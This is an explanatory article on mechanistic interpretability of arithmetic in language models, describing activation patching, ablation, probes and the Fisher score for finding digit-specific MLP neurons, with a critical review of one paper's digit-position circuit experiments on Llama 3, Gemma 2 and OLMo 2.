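# Finding the neurons that do arithmetic in language models: the Fisher score, gradient attribution and the circuits they yield

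## Neurons, circuits and interventions in a language model that adds numbers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's output from the numbers inside the network. Simple arithmetic is a standard test case because anyone can check the answer and a researcher can generate thousands of prompts that differ only in their digits. A modern language model completes "347 + 231 =" with "578" without writing any intermediate steps, so it must compute the sum internally. Since about 2023, several groups have tried to locate that computation, first in whole layers and then in single units called neurons. A subset of components thought to carry out a task is called a circuit, and much of the work consists of testing whether a proposed circuit really does so.

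*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 347 + 231, which is convenient because no column produces a carry (7 + 1 = 8, 4 + 3 = 7, 3 + 2 = 5). Most of the experiments use Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. It is small and old by current standards, but it adds three-digit numbers almost without error and fits on a single graphics card.

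### The residual stream and the MLP neuron

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3 8B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, which researchers usually number from 0 to 31. Each layer changes the vector only by adding to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

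This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final token, here the "=" sign, to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, and "578" gets the highest probability if its logit is the highest.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads. At a given position, each head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. Without attention, the stream at "=" would contain nothing about 347 or 231. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time, so it can combine the information attention has brought there but can't read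 from other positions.

Inside each MLP layer of Llama 3 8B sit 14,336 hidden units, and an MLP neuron is one of these units. It takes in the stream and produces a single number, its activation. It also has a fixed vector of 4,096 entries, its value vector, which training has set and which no prompt changes. The output of the whole layer is the sum of all value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation:

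MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₄₃₃₆v₁₄₃₃₆

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis on this decomposition, which goes back to Geva and colleagues (2021). The decomposition tightly limits what one neuron can do. A given neuron adds the same vector to the stream on "347 + 231 =" as on "261 + 512 =", only in different amounts. Its effect on the answer therefore depends on how its activation varies with the prompt and on how its value vector affects the rest of the computation. A neuron's activation could track the digits perfectly even if its value vector pointed in a direction that made no difference to the logits.

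How the activation itself arises differs between models. In older ones such as GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, the neuron takes the dot product of the stream x with one input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The Llama models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which *LLaMA* (2023) took over from earlier work by Shazeer. Each neuron then has two input vectors, g and u, and multiplies their two responses:

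a = S(g·x) × (u·x), where S(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If g·x is 2 and u·x is 0.5, then S(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is 0.88. If u·x is −0.5, the activation is −0.88, and the neuron subtracts its value vector instead of adding it. So a strongly negative activation in a Llama model can matter as much as a strongly positive one. The sum over value vectors keeps the same form, and Nikankin and colleagues treat the product of S(g·x) and u·x as the neuron's activation.

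### One token or three

The way a model splits numbers into tokens determines what it must compute in each pass. Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it receives "347 + 231 =" as four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and must produce all three digits of 578 in a single pass through its 32 layers. Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, splits the same prompt into eight tokens, one per digit or symbol, and produces "5", "7" and "8" in separate passes, adding each digit to the text before the next pass. In the first pass, it must work out the hundreds digit, including any carry from the tens, but it can leave the units digit for later.

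Baeumel and colleagues point out that the two kinds of model have in effect learned different tasks. A model like Gemma 2 outputs one digit at a time, so components devoted to a single digit would be unsurprising there. Llama 3 has a single token for 578, and nothing in the token's form shows that it ends in 8. If the network still handles units, tens and hundreds separately, it must have learned to do so in training.

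Tokenization also limits which numbers the experiments use. When the answer is a single token, a researcher can read the probability of the whole number at one position, so most studies keep operands and results within the single-token range. That range goes up to 999 in Llama 3 but only 520 in GPT-J and in Pythia, another family of open models. The first LLaMA models, released in 2023, split every number into digits.

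### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, the source prompt might be "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773, and the base prompt "347 + 231 =", whose answer is 578. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and stores the activation of the component under study, which may be a whole layer's output, an attention head or a single neuron. The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, overwrites the component's activation with the stored one at the chosen point, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If 578 becomes less probable and 773 more probable, the component carried information that distinguishes the two sums, and the later layers used it.

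The usual measure of the effect comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. With p for the probabilities before the patch and q for those after it, their indirect effect is

½ × [ (q(773) − p(773)) / p(773) + (p(578) − q(578)) / q(578) ]

In an invented example, suppose the patch lowers the probability of 578 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 773 from 0.001 to 0.010. The first term is 9, the second is 0.5, and the effect is 4.75. Almost all of the effect comes from 773, which still has a probability of only 1%, because both terms measure relative change. This looks like a weakness, but perhaps a mild one in practice, because Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions using differences in log probability, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same top components using logits.

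A patch can only reveal the effect of information that differs between the two prompts. If the base and source prompts share their first operand, patching a component that carries only that operand will have no effect. Experimenters therefore choose pairs that differ in exactly one respect.

Ablation removes a component's information without replacing it with information from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. The component may seldom take that value, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike anything from training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over many prompts. Nikankin and colleagues average over prompts with all operands from 0 to 300 and all four operators, which preserves what such prompts have in common (a number comes next) but removes information about which numbers they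 contained. The result can depend on which average is used. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, wanted to block all exchange between tokens in the early layers of Llama 3 8B. Cruder methods, such as letting each token attend only to itself, made the model fail. When they replaced each position's vector with its average over prompts with the same token in that position, the model could still add.

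Linear probes read a model's activations without changing them. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer and position for thousands of prompts and trains a separate linear classifier to predict the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B to choose among 1,000 possible answers. The probes were highly accurate only at the final token, and only from layer 16 onwards. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on about 9,400 correctly answered prompts. Their probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29. A successful probe shows that the answer is present in a form that a linear classifier can extract, but only an intervention can test whether the model itself relies on that form.

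All of this bears on single components. To judge a proposed circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The score is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Nikankin and colleagues measure "performance" as the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, which equals 1 whenever the model is right. If the full model scores 1.0, the model with every component ablated scores 0.40, and the model with only the circuit left running scores 0.94, then faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.90. Subtracting 0.40 avoids crediting the circuit for the score that a network still gets after losing all information about the operands. A faithfulness of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the answers are right. Definitions also vary, so scores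 from different papers are hard to compare directly. Mamidanna and colleagues, for instance, count the share of prompts that the reduced model gets right among those that the full model gets right, with no baseline subtracted.

A circuit is sufficient if the model still adds correctly after researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if the model stops adding correctly after they ablate the circuit. Neither property implies the other. The network may have a working backup for a sufficient circuit, so the model can still add without it, and a necessary circuit may be only one step in the computation. Sufficiency also depends on how much of the rest of the model is ablated. Naganna and colleagues' tests leave the attention heads and all layers before 16 intact, so a set of neurons that passes is sufficient only for the late part of the computation.

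### Where the addition happens

Stolfo and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply such interventions to arithmetic in transformer language models, and later work assumes their account. They mainly studied GPT-J, giving it questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" in six wordings for each of the four operations, with two solved examples in front. They patched the output of every attention block and every MLP layer at every token position. The large effects clustered in a few places. Early MLPs mattered at the operand tokens, as expected, since those tokens were what differed between the prompts. At the final token, attention mattered in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs mattered around layer 20.

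That pattern suggests that attention brings the operands to the end of the prompt and the MLPs then compute the result, but the late MLPs might only be passing the operands along. So Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that had different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operand information should still have an effect, while one that carries only the result should have almost none.

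The attention effects kept their shape, with the peak at layer 13 in both settings. The late MLPs at the final token, which had accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale), fell to 4.4%. Their share also fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. This control is the strongest part of the paper because it separates two explanations that were both consistent with the first experiment. The late MLPs' share was also low in two other tasks, at 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number already in the prompt and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. These MLPs therefore seem to be specific to calculation, since producing a number does not by itself account for their effect.

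Later studies, using other methods and mostly Llama 3 8B, give a more precise account. Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads, together with the MLPs, are enough for a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition. One head in layer 15 copies the second operand to the final token, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Baeumel and colleagues patched whole attention modules and also found that information about the second operand reaches the final token at layer 15, and information about the first at layer 16.

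Mamidanna and colleagues took the opposite approach, removing connections until the model failed. On sums of three numbers, Llama 3 8B kept 99.5% of its correct answers when the final token could take information from the operand tokens only in layers 15 and 16. The same reduced network kept only 85% on two-number addition, so the removed connections matter for some prompts. Still, three groups using different procedures agree on the layers where operand information reaches the final token, and probes begin to detect the answer at the same depth. This agreement covers only one model, and the layer numbers should not be expected to apply to others.

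The division of labour between attention and MLP modules seems to carry over, at least to models that can add. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, converted the residual stream of GPT-NeoX-20B into a next-token prediction after every attention and MLP module, as if that module were the last. The first operand was the top prediction after at least one attention module in 49% of the prompts and the second in 45%, and neither ranked among the top predictions after any MLP. For larger sums, the correct result emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic, showed no such division. The method evidently misses some of the information the model uses, since for many prompts that the model solves, only one of the two operands appears among the predictions. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar arrangement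 in a small transformer that learned modular addition, where the "=" token attends to the two operands and the MLP of the second layer is critical for the sum.

None of this identifies individual MLP neurons. Stolfo and colleagues considered it impractical to patch every neuron in a model with billions of parameters. In their one finer-grained experiment, "neurons" means the 4,096 coordinates of an MLP layer's output in GPT-J. They ranked these coordinates at layer 19 by effect and compared the top 400 across tasks. Half of the top coordinates for sums in digits recurred for sums in number words, against 22% for number retrieval and about 10%, the overlap expected by chance, for factual questions. This is decent evidence that different tasks use the same layer differently. But each hidden unit's value vector can affect all 4,096 coordinates, so a list of important coordinates does not identify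 the units that produced them.

Llama 3 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, and 229,376 of them are in the 16 layers from layer 16 onwards, where the model forms the answer. Patching each of these 229,376 neurons separately on 100 pairs of prompts would take about 23 million runs of the model. Most of the neurons probably contribute little (Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 per layer were enough for high faithfulness), but a researcher cannot tell which ones matter from their position and needs another criterion. It could be how a neuron's activation responds to the digits, how the answer changes when someone alters the activation, or what the neuron's value vector writes into the residual stream. These criteria may select different neurons, in which case the researcher must also determine which criterion finds the ones that do the adding.

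## The Fisher score: how well a neuron's activation separates digit pairs

The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units column but otherwise have little in common. A neuron that helps to produce the units digit should have a similar activation on all three, and a different one on sums that end in other digits. The Fisher score measures this by dividing the variance of the neuron's activation between classes of prompts by the variance within the classes. Baeumel and colleagues compute it for MLP neurons at each of the three digit positions. Neurons whose score exceeds a threshold become the candidate circuit for that position.

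### From iris species to neurons

The ratio comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), he used four measurements of flowers from three species of iris and looked for the weighted sum that best separated the species. His criterion was the difference between the species' means divided by the standard deviation within a species. A difference of one centimetre between two species separates them well if flowers of the same species differ by a millimetre, but poorly if they differ by three centimetres.

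Fisher's method weighs all the measurements together, whereas the Fisher score applies the same kind of ratio to one measurement at a time. Machine-learning researchers use the score for feature selection, which means choosing which of thousands of measured quantities (features) to give to a classifier. Gu, Li and Han (2012), in *Generalized Fisher Score for Feature Selection*, count it among the most widely used criteria for this task. They also explain that people who want a good set of features score each feature separately because there are far too many sets to search. For example, one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons but more than 10²⁵⁷ different sets of 100 neurons.

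The same formula is used in very different fields. *Ant Colony based Feature Selection Heuristics for Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (2014) uses it to rank image features for tracing blood vessels in the eye. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, use a two-class version to find the entries of a language model's hidden states that best separate hallucinated answers from sound ones, then train a small classifier on those entries. In this kind of feature selection, the classifier is trained after the features are chosen, so it can learn to use any feature that carries information. But when a researcher scores a language model's neurons, the later layers are already trained, and they may not use a neuron even if it carries information.

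### The formula and an example

To compute the score, a researcher first sorts the prompts into classes. Baeumel and colleagues label each prompt with the pair of operand digits at the position under study, so 347 + 231 belongs to class 71 for the units, class 43 for the tens and class 32 for the hundreds. For each class c, let n_c be the number of prompts, μ_c the neuron's average activation on them, and σ_c² the variance of its activation around that average. Let μ be its average over all prompts. The score of neuron i at position d is then

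F(i, d) = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

where both sums run over all classes. The numerator grows as the class averages move away from the overall average, and the denominator grows as activations scatter around the average of their own class.

Take an invented neuron and nine prompts, three for each of three units pairs. The overall average activation is 12/9, or 4/3.

| Units pair | Activations | Class average | Between-class term | Within-class term |
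|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 3 × (2 − 4/3)² = 4/3 | 8 |
| 4 + 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 3 × (0 − 4/3)² = 16/3 | 2 |
| 2 + 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 × (2 − 4/3)² = 4/3 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 12 |

The score is 8/12, or about 0.67, so this neuron belongs to the units circuit at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9. Most of the within-class sum comes from 7 + 1, where the activation ranges from 0 to 4. Prompts in that class share only their units digits, so the scatter may well be a response to the tens or hundreds digits, which would count as noise in the units score. If the three activations in that class had been 3, 2 and 1, the within-class sum would be 6 and the score would be 1.33.

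### Digit pairs as classes

Column addition consists of small tasks such as 7 + 1, which Baeumel and colleagues labeled by digit pair for simplicity. An earlier paper supported this choice. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found through probes and interventions that language models represent a number digit by digit, with a separate circular code for each digit.

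The neuron in the example has the same average on 7 + 1 and 2 + 6 and a lower one on 4 + 3, so it appears to respond to a result digit of 8. However, its score is not evidence of that. If the 2 + 6 class had been 7 + 2 instead, with all nine activations unchanged, the score would still be 0.67, but the neuron would respond to a first digit of 7, regardless of the second. The formula uses the labels only to group prompts and does not include the sum of the two digits. A neuron that depends on only one operand can therefore score as high as one that depends on the result.

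Real models contain neurons of both types. Baeumel and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B and plotted their average activation for every digit pair. Neuron 2862 in layer 21, from the units circuit, responds when the result ends in 6. Others respond to a digit in one operand, which involves no addition. Neuron 425 in layer 15, also from the units circuit, responds when the second operand ends in 2, and neuron 232 in layer 17, from the tens circuit, responds when the first operand has a 0 in the tens place.

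Grouping the same prompts by result digit would help to distinguish neurons that track an operand digit from those that track the result digit. If a neuron's activation is exactly proportional to the units digit of the first operand, it never varies within a digit-pair class, so the score's denominator is 0 and the score is infinite. With result digits as classes, the same neuron scores only about 0.33, because the result digit accounts for a quarter of the variance of either operand digit among all carry-free pairs, and 0.25/0.75 is about 0.33. A neuron exactly proportional to the result digit has an infinite score under both groupings.

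The choice of classes also builds in the assumption that the interesting neurons respond to one column at a time. A neuron that fired only when the answer was exactly 578 would be highly relevant to 347 + 231, but it would have a negligible score at all three positions. The units pair would explain only about 1% of its variance, since it would not fire on most prompts ending in 7 + 1, and the tens and hundreds pairs would each explain about 2% or less. A neuron whose activation rose in proportion to the whole result would score about 64 for the hundreds and almost nothing elsewhere, because the hundreds digit accounts for nearly all the variation in a three-digit number. It would enter the hundreds circuit although it tracks rough magnitude. Circuits selected by Fisher score are therefore bound to look digit-wise to some extent, and better evidence for digit-wise processing has to come from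 interventions.

### What a threshold means

To find the neurons, Baeumel and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 addition prompts and 1,000 subtraction prompts. Every addition prompt began with the solved example "157 + 431 = 588", followed by a new sum with three-digit operands, a three-digit result and no carry in any column. Because they regard the Fisher score as a relative measure, they tuned the threshold, trying values from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. As a rule of thumb, they take scores near 0 to mean no power to discriminate, 0.1 to 1.0 weak to moderate power, and above 1.0 strong power.

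Two conversions make the numbers easier to judge. The first uses the fact that the between-class and within-class sums add up to the total variation of the activation. The share of the variance that the digit pair explains is therefore

share = F / (1 + F)

and for the invented neuron it is 8/20, or 40%. Regression analysis calls this share R², and Fisher (1938) himself pointed out that finding a discriminant function is formally analogous to fitting a multiple regression. Gu and colleagues' version for whole sets of features divides by the total variation from the outset. For a single feature, and without the small correction term they add for numerical reasons, it gives exactly this share and so ranks neurons in the same order.

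The second conversion leads to the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard test of whether group averages differ by more than chance. Its F statistic divides each of the two sums by its degrees of freedom. With N prompts and C classes,

F(i, d) = F statistic × (C − 1) / (N − C)

In a carry-free sum, the two units digits add up to at most 9, which leaves 55 of the 100 possible pairs. With 1,000 prompts, the factor is 54/945, or about 0.057.

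| Threshold | Share of variance explained | F statistic (units, 1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 15.8 |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 17.5 |

If a neuron has nothing to do with the digits, its F statistic averages about 1, so its Fisher score averages about 0.06. The score is above 0 because averages over about 18 prompts per class always differ a little by chance. For the hundreds, where neither operand can start with 0, only 36 pairs remain and the chance level is about 0.04. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, an unrelated neuron's score at the units position will stay within a few hundredths of 0.06, and even among 229,376 neurons hardly any should reach 0.2 by chance.

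So a neuron that passes even the lowest threshold almost certainly responds to the digits, but it may not respond mainly to them. At a score of 0.6, the units pair explains only 37.5% of the variance. Part of that is due to chance, and the usual correction for the number of classes lowers it to about 34%. By Baeumel and colleagues' own rule of thumb, all their thresholds below 1.0 admit neurons with weak to moderate discriminating power.

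The score expected by chance also depends on the sample. With nine prompts in three classes, as in the invented example, an unrelated neuron with bell-shaped activations would average 0.5 and would reach 0.67 or more about one time in five. A threshold from one experiment therefore can't be applied without adjustment to another with fewer prompts or more classes.

The share of variance also limits how much the circuits can overlap. If the experimenter draws evenly from all carry-free sums, the digits in one column are independent of those in another, and a neuron's shares for units, tens and hundreds can add up to no more than about 100%. A neuron can then pass a threshold of 0.6 at two positions, but it can hardly pass it at all three, and it can't score clearly above 1.0 at more than one. Baeumel and colleagues report that less than 2% of neurons belong to more than one circuit at thresholds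 of 0.7 and above, and they read this as a first indication that the model handles the columns separately. They may be right, but the formula also makes overlap less likely. To belong to two circuits at 0.7, a neuron would need two digit pairs to explain 82% of its variance, which leaves very little for anything else.

### Fisher information, gradients and cost

The Fisher score can be confused with two other quantities in statistics, the score function and Fisher information. Both are based on the likelihood. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) defined the likelihood as a function of a population's unknown parameters that is proportional to the probability of the observed data. The score function is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a parameter. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative over the data the statistical model could produce.

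A coin that lands heads with probability θ illustrates the score function and the Fisher information. The score function is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails. For a fair coin these values are 2 and −2, each with probability one half, so the Fisher information is 4. In a neural network the parameters are usually the weights, and computing either quantity means taking gradients through the network. The Fisher score for feature selection uses no likelihood or derivative. Some machine-learning papers also attach Fisher's name to gradient-based measures of importance, so a reader has to check which quantity a paper means.

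The Fisher score takes little compute because it needs no gradients. The researcher runs the model forwards once per prompt, records the activations and computes class averages and variances from them. For 1,000 prompts, the 229,376 neurons in the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B yield about 229 million numbers at one token position, which fit into less than a gigabyte. The same recording works for all three digit positions, since only the labels change. Patching every neuron individually, by contrast, would take millions of runs.

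The method requires class labels, so a researcher has to decide beforehand what the neurons might distinguish. Baeumel and colleagues chose the method because it is simple and works on models of different sizes. They concede that other methods, such as gradient-based attribution, may yield more precise circuits.

### What the score leaves out

If two neurons have identical activations on every prompt, they get identical scores, and a researcher who selects by threshold keeps both or neither. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2016) note in their survey, *Feature Selection*, that this is a general drawback of methods that rate features one by one. Yao and colleagues had this problem when they ranked whole layers, because the best-scoring layers tended to be neighbours with nearly the same content. They now lower a layer's score according to its similarity to the layers already chosen.

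A duplicate feature is redundant in a classifier, but keeping it in a circuit is arguably correct, since both neurons add their value vectors to the residual stream and removing one would change the stream. Duplicates are more of a problem when people interpret the size of a circuit, because a thousand selected neurons may carry far fewer than a thousand distinct pieces of information.

A more serious problem is that the Fisher score misses information that two neurons carry only jointly, and Gu and colleagues developed their generalized score partly to deal with this. Suppose neuron A has activations 11, 1 and −9 on three prompts with 7 + 1, and 9, −1 and −11 on three prompts with 4 + 3. Neuron B has activations 10, 0 and −10 in both classes. A's score is 6/400, or 0.015, and B's is 0, so any reasonable threshold would exclude both. But A minus B separates the classes perfectly, since it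 is 1 on every prompt with 7 + 1 and −1 on every prompt with 4 + 3. A transformer can easily form this difference. If B's value vector is the exact opposite of A's, the MLP output already contains A minus B, because it sums the neurons' contributions. How often trained models do this with digits is an open question that single-neuron scores can't answer.

The formula also compares only averages. Baeumel and colleagues describe the Fisher score as information-theoretic, whereas Li and colleagues classify it as similarity-based. The distinction matters in practice because mutual information, the standard information-theoretic measure, is above zero whenever the distribution of activations differs between classes, even if the averages are the same. For example, a neuron's activation might be 3 or −3, equally often, on prompts with 7 + 1 and always 0 on other prompts. Its activation would identify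 exactly which prompts contain 7 + 1, but every class average would be 0, and so would the Fisher score. This case is unlikely in older models, whose neurons seldom have strongly negative activations, but it could arise in Llama models, whose gated neurons take large values of either sign.

The Fisher score doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the answer, which is its most important omission for finding circuits. Dividing all nine activations in the worked example by 1,000 leaves the score at 0.67, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, but the neuron now adds a thousandth as much to the residual stream. The formula also leaves out the neuron's value vector. A high score therefore makes a neuron a candidate, and Baeumel and colleagues then test their candidates by patching them.

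## Digit-position circuits: what happens when Fisher-selected neurons are patched

If the neurons with high units scores produce the units digit, patching all of them at once should change that digit of the answer and leave the tens and hundreds alone. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on four models, for each digit position in both addition and subtraction. They call the neurons above the threshold for one position a digit-position circuit. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared in December 2025 in the Findings of IJCNLP-AACL, a computational linguistics conference. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment since, although several have run related ones.

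### One patch and eight possible answers

The paper's example uses 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source. The researcher patches only the units neurons at the "=" sign and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The units neurons now carry the activations for 1 + 2 instead of 7 + 1. If they determine the units digit, the model should answer 573, with the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

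The model would be unlikely to produce 573, which is the wrong answer to both sums, unless it handled the units separately. The example is a poor test of specificity, though, because 578 and 773 both have a 7 in the tens place. The answer would be 573 even if the patch had replaced the tens digit too.

The pairs in the experiments avoid this problem. Each pair shares one operand, and the other operand differs in every column, as in 123 + 456 = 579 (base) and 123 + 562 = 685 (source). No column produces a carry, so the two results also differ in every digit, and mixing their digits gives eight distinct numbers. Baeumel and colleagues write each mixture as three letters, using b for a digit from the base and s for one from the source, so bbs is 575, bsb is 589 and sbb is 679. Patching the units neurons should raise only the probability of bbs.

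For each operator there are two sets of 200 pairs, one in which the second operand varies and one in which the first does. The prompts have the same form as those used to compute the Fisher scores, with one solved example in front. As printed, the subtraction template keeps the numbers of the addition example, so it reads 157 − 431 = 588. If the prompts contained this false equation, it did not hurt the models' accuracy. The models are the base versions (without instruction tuning) of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, which is from an open model family by the Allen Institute for AI. All four solve at least 98.5% of the carry-free problems.

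Baeumel and colleagues patched only layers in which information about the varying operand has already reached the final token. For addition in Llama 3 8B, they patched layers 15 to 24 when the second operand varies and 16 to 24 when the first does. Extending the patch to layer 28 made no significant difference. In the 70B model, the information arrives at layer 39, and they patched layers 39 to 56 for addition.

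### Where the probability went

The table below gives the results for addition in Llama 3 8B when the second operand varies. The numbers in the left column come from the example pair 579 and 685, but the changes are averages over all 200 pairs, in percentage points. The last row follows because all probabilities add up to 100%.

| Answer in the example | Digits from the source | Units neurons patched | Tens neurons patched | Hundreds neurons patched |
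|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 | none | −78.9 | −57.3 | −77.0 |
| 575 | units | **+30.9** | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 589 | tens | +0.9 | **+22.8** | +0.5 |
| 679 | hundreds | +0.9 | +1.5 | **+45.6** |
| 585 | tens and units | +10.6 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| 675 | hundreds and units | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 689 | hundreds and tens | +0.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| 685 | all | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Any other token | | +29.8 | +26.1 | +24.8 |

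The intended mixture gains the most in each column. The hundreds patch works best, raising the probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. Baeumel and colleagues conclude from these gains, and from the small changes in most other mixtures, that each circuit affects only its own digit.

That conclusion is too strong, at least for the units. Patching the units neurons reduces the base answer's share by 78.9 points, and only 39% of that goes to the intended mixture. Another 18 points go to mixtures in which the tens or hundreds digit comes from the source, mostly to the one in which both the tens and the units have changed. The remaining 30 points go to none of the eight mixtures.

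Baeumel and colleagues report probabilities only for the eight mixtures, so we can't tell where those 30 points went. If they went to numbers such as 573 and 576, the patch disturbed the units digit without setting it to the right value, and the circuit would still be specific to the units. If they went to 544 or to tokens that aren't numbers, the patch did more general damage. Between 39% and 77% of the probability that the base answer lost therefore went to answers with the same tens and hundreds digits. For the other two groups of neurons, the share that went to answers in which only the patched digit changed is 40% to 85% for tens and 59% to 91% for hundreds.

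Still, the three patches have clearly different effects. One can add up, for each digit position, the gains of all mixtures that contain the source's digit there:

| Neurons patched | Source's units digit | Source's tens digit | Source's hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | +46.9 | +14.7 | +6.7 |
| Tens | +2.4 | +29.0 | +6.6 |
| Hundreds | +1.1 | +6.1 | +51.6 |

Patching each group of neurons transfers the digit at that group's position at least three times as often as either of the other digits. If the three groups had the same function, the rows would look alike. This is good evidence that the groups specialise by digit position, though far from completely.

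### Flip rates and the larger model

An average gain in probability doesn't show how often the answer changes, so Baeumel and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction switches from the base answer to the intended mixture. The next table covers the sets in which the second operand varies. Each cell gives the gain in percentage points, with the flip rate in brackets.

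| Model and task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 30.9 (51%) | 22.8 (33%) | 45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 28.5 (49%) | 14.4 (19.5%) | 36.3 (51%) |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 23.2 (24%) | 17.7 (15%) | 29.7 (33.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.8 (20.5%) | 11.3 (7.5%) | 15.9 (10.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 27.8 (44%) | 42.6 (54%) | 37.4 (51.5%) |
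| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 50.3 (64%) | 44.7 (53%) | 45.3 (54.5%) |

Patching the hundreds in Llama 3 8B works best, but almost a third of the pairs still don't give the intended answer. In the pairs that flip, the intended answer has an average probability of at most 67% (45.79 divided by 0.685), which is lower than the probability the model gave the original sum. The tens are the hardest position in both Llama models but not in OLMo 2, where the tens patch flips more than half of the sums. The pattern is similar when the first operand varies instead of the second, with flip rates of 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5% for addition in Llama 3 8B.

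The patches usually don't change the 70B model's answer. Flip rates range from 7.5% to 33.5%, and in the other two sets they fall as low as 3.5%, for the tens digit in subtraction. But the patches' effect is more precise than in the 8B model, with 62% to 72% of the probability lost by the base answer going to the intended mixture, compared with 39% to 59%. The selected neurons in the 70B model seem to carry digit-specific information, but they usually don't determine the answer. Other neurons or layers may supply the same information, or the threshold may exclude too many neurons that contribute.

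OLMo 2's answers, by contrast, flip often, but the units patch for addition also changes the hundreds digit. The mixture in which only the hundreds digit comes from the source gains 11.3 points, although the patch did not target the hundreds circuit. Across all mixtures, the source's units digit gains 39 points and its hundreds digit gains 22. The threshold for this units circuit is 0.4, the lowest value that Baeumel and colleagues tried, so the circuit includes neurons for which the units pair explains less than a third of the variance.

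### The choice of threshold and a missing control

These results are for the best of seven thresholds in each case, which Baeumel and colleagues chose by the size of the intervention's effect. They mention no separate pairs for making that choice, so they apparently used the same 200 pairs to pick the threshold and measure the effect. This would make the reported effects somewhat too high, because the best of seven results is partly due to chance. The bias is probably small. With 200 pairs, a flip rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and picking the best of seven similar circuits would add a few points at most, which cannot explain a gain from almost zero to 46%.

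A bigger concern is that the best threshold changes with the set of pairs. For addition in Llama 3 8B, it is 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds when the second operand varies, but 0.4 and 0.8 when the first does. The neurons in the tens circuit therefore depend on which operand the experimenter changes, which is awkward if the circuit is supposed to be a fixed part of the model that adds the tens digits. The paper also reports the thresholds inconsistently. A footnote on circuit size gives 0.5 for the units and 0.6 for the tens, while the tables of results give 0.6 and 0.5.

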